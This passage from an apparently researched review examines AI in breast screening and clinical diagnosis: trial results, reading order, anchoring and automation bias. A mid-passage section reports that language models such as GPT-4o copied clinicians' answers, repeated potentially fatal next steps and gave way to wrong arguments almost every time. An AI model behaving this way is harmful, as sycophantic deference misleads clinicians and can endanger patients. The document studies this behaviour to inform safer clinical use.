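Finding cancers of the last kind is called overdiagnosis. Estimates of how common it is in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. No test can identify it in an individual woman, so researchers compare the total number of cancers in two groups over many years to see whether the group with less detection catches up. According to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, short follow-up can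 hide the overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), and the harm is real because doctors always treat DCIS once they diagnose it.

The expert panel behind *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks MASAI's extra cancers point to a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring about DCIS, but otherwise it is weak evidence, because a cancer that would never have spread can look the same as a dangerous one caught early.

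The fact that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for DCIS also doesn't help much. DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so it rarely appears as an interval cancer. At most seven of the interval cancers in the triage group and four in the other group were not invasive. Sensitivity for DCIS will therefore look high under any design, regardless of how much DCIS the software finds.

Fewer cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence, and fewer advanced cancers would be better still. Sánchez notes that the trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

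### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a warning

PRAIM kept two radiologists for every woman. It ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with software made by the Berlin company Vara. The software spoke up at two points, and only when its score was near one end of the scale:

- **Before reading:** it tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
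- **After reading:** if the radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated highly suspicious, it raised an alert and outlined the area. The radiologist could then keep or change the decision.

The radiologists got no advice from the software on the rest. This design combines a first opinion on the women whose images look healthiest with a check, after the radiologists have decided, on those whose images look most suspicious.

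In the 260,739 examinations where at least one radiologist used the software, 3,959 scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the alert appeared in 2,233. They accepted it in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, of which 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS.

That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 122 in Aberdeen. Vara used a much stricter threshold, flagging 1.5% of examinations compared with nearly 15% in Aberdeen. The German alert also came earlier, appearing to one radiologist, often before anyone had compared the two readings. The Aberdeen alert came only after two readers and any arbiter had cleared the woman. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, which is probably too strong because the other radiologist read the same images independently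 and might have flagged some of the cancers.

### When radiologists choose which cases get the software

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read all the tagged mammograms quickly in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once and annotations did not transfer well between viewers when colleagues met to discuss a case.

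The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate share of the cancers. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the software, based on the team of readers and whether it had a "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, and little weight to those almost certain to be read one way. The correction changes the results a good deal.

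| Per 1,000 women | With software, raw | Without, raw | With software, corrected | Without, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

With the software, detection was about 8% higher in the raw data and 17.6% higher after correction (95% interval 5.7–30.8%). Recalls were 16% higher in the raw data but 2.5% lower after correction, a fall that could be due to chance. Radiologists' preference for using the software on normal-looking cases cannot explain the high raw recall rate, since it would have lowered the rate. The teams that used the software most must have recalled more women anyway.

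The correction is reasonable, and other statistical methods gave similar answers. A placebo test, in which the estimated effect should have been zero, gave 0.8%, give or take about ten percentage points. The method accounts for the tag but not for what a radiologist noticed in the images before choosing a viewer. If radiologists moved obviously suspicious cases to the old viewer, the study would understate the software's effect on detection and make its effect on recalls look better than it was. An extra warning should not make aggressive cancers harder to find, yet the corrected rate of high-grade invasive cancers was 0.6 per 1,000 with the software and 0.8 without, which hints that radiologists did move such cases.

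PRAIM raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. DCIS accounts for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Follow-up of the interval cancers and of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected should help determine how many of the extra diagnoses were useful. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, although the company did not control the radiologists' choices that caused the difficulty.

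### Three designs, one set of mammograms

MASAI and PRAIM each compared one design with double reading. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) simulated three designs on the same 249,402 examinations, nearly all those carried out in the Region of Southern Denmark over four years. The study ran Lunit's commercial program on the old images and combined its scores with the radiologists' original decisions.

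The software replaced the first reader in the first design and the second reader in the second. The third design gave the software a larger role in triage than MASAI did. The software alone cleared women with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest, and two radiologists read the mammograms of the remaining half. The researchers chose thresholds that would roughly halve the human reads in every design.

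| | Software replaces first reader | Software replaces second reader | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 (6.03 with double reading) | 6.09 | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| Change in sensitivity, percentage points | No clear change | −1.58 | +1.33 |
| Change in arbitrations per 100 women | +0.99 | +1.22 | −0.88 |
| Change in human reads | −48.8% | −48.7% | −49.7% |

With 2,033 cancers in the data, replacing the second reader lost about 32 of them and triage gained about 27.

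The first design in the table did better than the second because it kept the second readers, who in this region were more experienced than first readers and more accurate on every measure. The order of reading made no difference, since no reader in the simulation saw the software's answer. A programme that replaces one reader should therefore consider which reader it keeps. The choice matters most in services that pair an experienced reader with a novice.

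Triage also needed fewer arbitrations, because women at either end of the scale never received two opinions that had to be reconciled. It needed 1.87 fewer arbitrations per 100 women than replacing the first reader. If an arbitration takes as long as five reads, this saves the equivalent of about nine reads per 100 women, in addition to the 100 or so that each design saves.

Part of triage's advantage in detection probably has the same source. In all three designs, the software led to the recall of more women with interval cancers, whom the original readers had cleared, and fewer women whose cancers the programme had found. Under triage, the women with the highest scores went straight to assessment, so no arbiter could dismiss a correct flag. For the other two designs, Elhakim and colleagues had to simulate the missing arbitrations, assuming that arbiters would be as accurate as they had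 been when human readers disagreed. The London arbiters' treatment of software flags suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

Another weakness is that the researchers set the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate the software's accuracy. For triage, they chose thresholds that made the recall rate match that of double reading, but a service could not count on the same match with next year's mammograms. In London's live test, preset thresholds led to recall rates well above expectations.

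Danish guidelines do not allow software to replace both readers, so Mohammad Elhakim and colleagues recommend replacing the first. Elhakim said in RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* that preparations to use software in clinical screening are under way.

### Does a low score make the reader careless?

Neither the Danish simulation nor the one de Vries and colleagues built from GEMINI can show how radiologists behave when they know the software's score. In MASAI, a radiologist who opened a mammogram with a score of 3 knew that the software had rated it low-risk and that no second radiologist would read it. Either fact might lead to a quicker, less careful read.

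Readers in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Triage is meant to reduce the time spent on women with a one in 5,800 chance of a detectable cancer, so faster reading is not in itself a fault. Some of the difference would exist without a tag, since normal-looking images are quicker to read.

The PRAIM data allow a rough test of whether the tag made radiologists miss things. The software tagged mammograms in both groups, but the comparison group's radiologists submitted their reports without using its viewer.

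| Mammograms tagged "normal" | Read with software | Read without |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who used the software found cancer in these women little more than half as often as the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. But they sent just as many women to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more, so they don't seem to have been careless. The difference in cancers is also of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have moved the few suspicious-looking "normal" cases to the old viewer. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

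PRAIM's radiologists also had a colleague reading the same images. The evidence for a lone reader is MASAI's interval cancer rate, which rules out a large overall harm but could hide a smaller one. More missed cancers among women with low scores could be offset by fewer among those with a score of 10. To check for this, researchers would need to run the software on the comparison group's images too, then compare interval cancers among women with low scores in each group.

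Many missed cancers also receive low scores. In the Norwegian sample, 60% of the interval cancers had scored below 10 at the previous screen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. Many of these interval cancers were probably invisible at the time, and two human readers had also missed them, so a lone reader would have found few of them, especially if inattentive.

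If people add so little when they read low-scoring mammograms, a programme could leave those mammograms to the software. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms it had tagged "normal", and only 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving all mammograms tagged "normal" unread would still have raised detection by 16.7% and would have cut recalls by 15%. It would also have removed 57% of the reading, but only about 45% of the reading time, because tagged mammograms are quicker to read. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation of three-dimensional mammograms in which a similar rule cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

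The Spanish trial prospectively compared this approach with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women, according to a summary by the French Institut national du cancer. Radiologists had to read only about a third of the examinations. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. In MASAI, where a radiologist still looked at every low-scoring examination, specificity did not fall.

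## First opinion against second opinion: trials that change only the order

Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the software's score while they read each mammogram, so the trial could not show whether they would have done better by reading first and seeing the score afterwards. A few small experiments have compared the two orders using written cases or stored images, but most also changed something besides the order.

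### Seventy physicians and a customised GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. It covers the trial first reported in *From Tool to Teammate*. The researchers recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine and just over half still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two examiners marked each answer out of 19 without knowing whose it was.

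The software was GPT-4, with instructions to analyse the case separately and then compare its view with the physician's. The researchers assigned physicians at random to one of two orders:

- **AI first (27 physicians, 108 cases):** the physician pasted in the case, read the software's diagnoses and next steps, and then answered.
- **AI second (43 physicians, 146 cases):** the physician answered with the help of ordinary sources such as PubMed or Google, pasted in the case and the answer, read the software's analysis, and then kept or revised the answer.

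The software could also synthesize the two opinions in a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could then ask the software about any of this.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

For AI alone, the paper gives 90% in the abstract, and a mean of 87% and a median of 89.5% in the text. The table uses the mean because the other scores are means.

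Physicians scored higher with the software in either order, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the answers the AI-second physicians gave before they consulted the software. Some of their improvement may come from looking at the case again, and the trial didn't test a second look without the software.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. Its result gives good reason to doubt that either order is far better overall, but the trial could have missed a modest advantage.

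### A possible advantage for AI first

Physicians in the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1–16), the part of the answer that matters most to a patient. This part carried four of the 19 marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark per case. The two groups weighed the evidence for and against each diagnosis almost equally well.

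This result supports running a larger trial more than it supports choosing AI first. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated every case as independent although each physician contributed about four. A physician who does well on one case will probably do well on the next, so the interval is too narrow.

The groups also differed in more than the order. The synthesis appeared automatically for the AI-second physicians but was optional for the others, and the software failed to show it in 10% of AI-second cases. Six AI-second physicians did not always follow the procedure, and some of them, for example, pasted in the case without their own answer. A third of the AI-second group never asked the software anything beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. The AI-second physicians may have scored lower partly because they got less out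 of the software.

AI first may save a little time, since the physician does not have to answer twice. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with AI first and 688 with AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. They decided to exclude them after seeing the data.

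The software also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also larger, totaling 102 marks against 13 lost. The AI-first physicians never recorded an answer of their own, so the trial can't show which order misled more physicians.

### The software anchors on the physician

Everett and colleagues suspected that physicians who saw the AI's answer first would anchor on it. They also found that the AI anchored on the physician's answer. They had instructed it to complete its own analysis before considering that answer, but transcripts from the AI-second group suggested that it often did not.

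To check, they compared 58 of the software's analyses with the answers that AI-second physicians had given before consulting the software. Half of the analyses came from each group, and all came from two of the six cases.

| | Software had not seen a physician's answer | Software had seen the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Listed all three of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

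A second opinion that has seen the first is therefore not independent. It can also mislead the physician, who may mistake its agreement for confirmation. In the AI-second group, 97% said that the software's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing the software repeat their own ideas.

The sample was small, but a larger test gave a similar result. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of 67 answers from the same trial. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8.3% of runs when the prompt contained only the case, and in 79.4% when it also included the physician's answer.

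Copying can help if the physician is right. In the experiment with 61 published case records, the eight models were given an expert's reasoning that always included the correct diagnosis. This raised the share of runs that named that diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 configurations of the models improved.

The models also copied dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues wrote next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, and doctors rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. GPT-5 repeated 26% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. The risk from a single query is lower than these percentages. On average across all configurations, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, but only 5% in more than half of the runs.

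### Models that give way and models that don't

A model that is hard to mislead can also be hard to correct. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having a simulated clinician dispute each model's diagnosis after the model had chosen it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong |
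|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

A clinician learns very little from discussing a case with GPT-4o, because it accepts almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning offers a more independent view, but it rejected correct arguments about three quarters of the time. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a model that readily agrees for its answer before giving it any human reasoning, and using a model that rarely changes its answer as a separate second opinion rather than discussing the case with it. A hospital that also wants the two opinions combined can then show the model the clinician's view in a second query.

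Some designs, such as AI Consult in Kenya, cannot hide the clinician's answer from the AI because the AI has to check it. A simple change to the prompt may help. GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when working alone, but in 65.1% when given a misleading list. Telling the model that the clinician was not confident in the list eliminated this drop, and the model still benefited from expert lists. The same statement helped Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet still did slightly worse than it did alone.

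### Radiologists who answer first rarely change their minds

An earlier experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), tested how the order affects radiologists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the software's advice together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the advice and could revise them.

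The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. They changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they and the software disagreed. When the software flagged a finding, they reported it in their final answers 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the advice from the start. The gap was almost entirely in less serious findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%.

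Comparing findings on either side of the software's cutoff gives a better estimate of how much the advice influenced radiologists. The software flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just below and just above that level should look much alike. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing the advice, the figures were 25% and 40%. Since this second group rarely revised an answer, most of its 15-point increase must come from the images rather than the advice. The flag therefore probably accounts for about 13 points of the first group's 28-point increase.

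Showing the AI's advice first helped when the advice was right and hurt when the advice was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute.

| | Advice shown with the image | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small and uncertain, but they show how the better order depends on the software's accuracy. If early advice raises accuracy by two points when it is right and lowers it by four when it is wrong, it improves accuracy overall as long as the software is right more than two thirds of the time. The software in this experiment was right about 94% of all findings, but overall accuracy was only 91% with early advice and 90% without it.

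The radiologists could also say that they would ask a colleague about a finding, and both groups did so for about 1% of findings. When they saw something that the software had not flagged, those with early advice wanted a colleague's view 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For the most serious findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologists and the software agreed that a finding was present, the figures were 1% for those with early advice and 3% for those who had answered first. Early advice seems to have directed requests for help towards disagreements with the software, where a colleague is most useful. However, a few radiologists made many of the requests, and some made none.

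Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists who answered first found the advice helpful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that having to reopen a finished case may explain why they were less satisfied. The groups were small, and five of the 24 radiologists selected did not take part.

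### Prostate scans: two changes at once

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, studied both orders with the same eight radiologists looking for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the software's answer and made a final decision. At least a month later, they diagnosed 100 cases with the software's answer visible from the start. Before this second study, the researchers showed each radiologist their own accuracy and the software's from the first.

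Any difference between the two studies could therefore come from the order, the feedback or practice, but the differences were small. On the 50 cases that appeared in both studies, the radiologists were right 62.5% of the time alone, 65.7% when they answered first and 64.7% when they saw the software's answer first. The software alone was right 70% of the time. The radiologists' final agreement with the software rose only slightly, from 75.5% to 78.4%, even though they now knew that it was usually more accurate than they were.

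Time per case differed more, with a median of 123 seconds without the software, 145 with the software second and 116 with it first. Practice may have contributed to the 116-second median.

In the first study, the radiologists disagreed with the software in 181 of 600 readings, and they did worse by keeping their own answers.

| When radiologist and software disagreed | Readings | Software was right |
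|---|---|---|
| Radiologist gave way | 37 | 29 (78%) |
| Radiologist held out | 144 | 80 (56%) |

The radiologists had some sense of when to defer to the software, because it was right more often in the cases where they did. But it was also right in more than half of the cases where they kept their own opinion. If they had always deferred, their accuracy would have been 69% instead of 66%.

### Doctors who answered first and agreed more

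*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, a study of hormone disorders, found the opposite pattern. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone, then revised their answers after reading the output of PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. Six other doctors (three junior specialists and three residents) had PULSE's output from the start.

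Accuracy was similar, with 48–56% of first-choice diagnoses correct in the first group and 45–62% in the second. But the doctors who had answered first agreed more closely with the software, with a correlation of 0.72–0.88 between their results and PULSE's, compared with 0.29–0.75 for the others. PULSE worked from the case alone, so this agreement came from the doctors moving towards the software.

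The type of case may explain the conflict with the radiology results. Most of the doctors had probably seen few patients with these rare diseases, so they had good reason to accept advice, whereas the radiologists were judging the kind of images they read for a living. But the two groups in the PULSE study contained different doctors with different experience, and a few individuals could have produced the pattern. Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that answering first protects a clinician's independence.

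### What the clinician adds

Clinicians who used the software in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not score higher than the software alone. The software alone averaged 87%, two points above the better of the two assisted groups. That average is based on only 30 answers, and the difference could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this trial and two earlier ones, also finds no reliable advantage for physicians with GPT-4 over GPT-4 alone.

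Written cases favour the software, though, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written down what matters. That is a large part of a clinician's work, and the Nigerian study showed how much a model's advice can suffer when the notes leave something out. Clinicians also catch factual errors. One physician in the trial noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, and the model accepted the correction.

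*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI advice in a setting closer to practice. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the software and 75% with it. This suggests that advice can help during consultations as well as with finished case descriptions, but the comparison does not show which order works better.

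Clinicians may also contribute more than their scores suggest, because they and the software make different mistakes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US physicians to write treatment and follow-up plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician did some cases without AI and others with GPT-5.4. Their plans were better with GPT-5.4 but still scored below those of several models working alone. The physicians exchanged an average of fewer than two messages per case with the model and often left out its good recommendations.

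If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would, by calculation, have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. The marking also favoured long, explicit plans, because it often counted implied steps as missing. Still, the result suggests that combining the two opinions well may matter more than choosing the right order.

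Combining several clinicians' diagnoses is less promising. In the first prostate study, a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right in 55 of 75 cases, compared with 52 for the software. Chen and colleagues report a significant improvement, but they drew samples of 400 from only 75 cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. In the second study, the vote was right in 75 of 100 cases and the software in 76. Eight radiologists per scan would also be far too expensive for routine use.

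### How far the GPT-4 results still apply

Everett and colleagues enrolled their physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, and the gap between software and physicians on written cases had widened well before then. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

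The trial's scores are therefore out of date. A stronger model would probably raise both groups' scores, but it would also make each wrongly rejected suggestion more harmful. Based on the arithmetic from the X-ray experiment, better software strengthens the case for showing its answer first, provided that clinicians do not become much worse at noticing its remaining errors. Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice are the best way to check this.

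The AI's tendency to anchor on an earlier opinion has also changed. The models that Lopez and colleagues tested ranged from almost always following that opinion to resisting it, and changing only the reasoning setting could move GPT-5 most of the way between these extremes. A hospital cannot assume that its model will behave like GPT-4, or that its behavior will stay the same after an update.

Clinicians' habits have probably changed less. The physicians who used GPT-5.4 still left out much of its good advice, as the radiologists in the older experiments had. But Wu and colleagues did not vary the order, and the experiments that varied it all used weaker models than those of late 2026.

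## Complacency and its opposite: experiments with wrong advice

If a clinician and a program are equally accurate, the clinician will score the same by accepting all of the program's advice as by ignoring it. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether clinicians use advice well. To find out, researchers record a clinician's answers before and after showing them the program's advice, which is sometimes wrong.

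*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) sorts the results into eight patterns, each written as three digits. The digits stand for the clinician's first answer, the software's advice and the clinician's final answer, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Both agreed and were right |
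| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The clinician dropped a right answer that the software supported |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician rejected bad advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The clinician accepted good advice |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Disuse |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The clinician found the answer on a second look |
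| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody found the answer |

Researchers often report automation bias as a share of all readings, which makes studies hard to compare. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), for example, junior physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries with and without a language model. In 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without the model and wrong with it.

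If about 4% of all readings go from right to wrong after clinicians see a program's advice, that figure alone doesn't show how complacent they are, because it also depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose that a program is wrong in 5% of cases, and that clinicians working alone would get 80% of those right. If they are completely complacent and copy the program every time, 4% of all readings go from right to wrong. The result is the same if the program is wrong in half of all cases, clinicians alone would still get 80% of those right, and they are hardly complacent at all, giving up a right answer only one time in ten.

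### Planted errors and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

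| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. But the radiologists never recorded an answer without the suggestion, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

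*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) separates the effect of the advice more cleanly, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without software. On scans where the software falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, but the pattern matches the mammography results.

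Experience seems to protect against bad advice. It may also lead people to reject good advice, which neither of these results can show.

### Pathologists against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* had 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test. If a pathologist overestimates, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

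The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a working program and planted no errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common DNA test.

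In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, an expert switched sides of the 25% threshold to agree with the program. The switch was correct in 29 readings and wrong in 38, which gives an automation bias rate of 7%. Because this rate counts all assisted readings, it understates the risk when the program was wrong.

The experts' average error nevertheless fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. An estimate can get closer to the true value without crossing the line, and a small shift near the line can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the 38 moves may also have been unrelated to the program, since experts rarely give the same estimate twice. A second round without the program would have shown how many moves happen without its influence.

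Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 cases in 280 readings with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The errors were larger under pressure, at 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude from their experiment that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with so few cases and such variable errors, chance could easily explain the difference.

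Their evidence on anchoring is stronger. It treats the final answer as a weighted average:

**final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × software's estimate**

A weight *w* of 0 means the expert ignored the software, and 1 means the expert adopted its figure. For example, an expert who moves from 20% to 35% after seeing the software's 60% has a weight of 15/40, or about 0.38. In a statistical model, the weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. On a related measure, the rise under time pressure was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

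A weight near a half is about right when the adviser is independent and as good as oneself, though people typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3. However, the experts also moved towards the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far. More experienced experts moved less. Experts who moved more felt more confident in their assisted answers, so a pathologist's confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice was worth following.

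### Clinicians who answered first and held on

Studies in which clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice point to the opposite problem. Cabitza and colleagues pooled six of their own, with 314 professionals in all:

- 12 radiologists reading knee scans
- 7 orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays
- 21 clinicians reading heart traces
- 274 clinicians judging endoscopy images or videos, in three studies

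In most of these studies, the researchers set the advice to be right about 80% of the time.

When the advice contradicted them, the clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. They kept it about five times as often as they changed it when they were right and the software was wrong, but still nearly twice as often when they were wrong and the software was right. Rejecting correct advice was therefore a more common error than accepting wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 3.5 according to its pooled analysis.

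The spinal X-rays were an exception. The specialists deferred to the software in 44% of disagreements and their accuracy rose by 9 points, the largest gain in any of the studies, even though the software was less accurate than they were on average. Cabitza and colleagues call this a "spur effect", meaning that even mediocre advice can prompt people to think again. Looking at the image a second time without advice might have helped just as much. The study also had only seven participants and 12 images.

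Cabitza and colleagues propose a single score for how well people use advice. Each *N* below is the number of cases with that pattern, and the plain *N* is the total:

**appropriate reliance = (*N*011 + *N*101 + *N*001 + *N*000↓ + *N*111↑) / *N***

The arrows show whether the clinician's confidence rose or fell. A case in which everyone was wrong counts as a success only if confidence fell, and one in which everyone was right counts only if it rose.

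The pooled score was 28%, ranging from 17% for the heart traces to 39% for the spinal X-rays. The score is much harsher than its name suggests, and 28% does not mean that clinicians mishandled the advice in nearly three quarters of cases. The software contradicted them in only 27% of cases, so a clinician who settled every disagreement correctly, but whose confidence never changed when the software agreed, would score about 27%. That rates as "poor" on Cabitza and colleagues' own scale. For a hospital testing a product, separate counts of patterns 100 and 010 would be easier to interpret and would show which fault to correct.

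Clinicians answered first in all six studies, so the results can't show whether disuse would still have been the more common fault if they had seen the advice first.

### A colleague's mistake or a program's

The source of an opinion also affects how closely people check it. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either a colleague or a program had already marked. The images came from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. The researchers randomized whether a person or the program went first, and whether the second reader knew which.

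Second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or the program had read first. But the published rates combine the two cases, so they don't show that radiologists became more careful specifically because they were checking software.

A separate analysis suggests that second readers did treat the program differently. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the program had read first. Most of this advantage came from radiologists reversing false alarms. They rejected 63% of the program's marks on large, harmless specks of calcium but only 21% (9 of 42) of its marks on harmless masses. Advice is probably hardest to resist when the image is ambiguous.

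The extra scrutiny also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the program had correctly marked, though they dismissed none that a colleague had marked. In six of the 13 cases they didn't know that the program had gone first, so prejudice against software can't be the whole explanation. Most of the cancers were small or subtle. The program also made many false marks, which may have led the readers to trust its correct ones less, as seems to have happened with the London arbiters.

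Careful checking did not make up for a weaker first reader. Final accuracy was lower when the program went first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the program raised more false alarms. The second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they saw far more cancers than they would in a screening clinic. One author works for the company that makes the program.

### Sixty patients who contradicted the label

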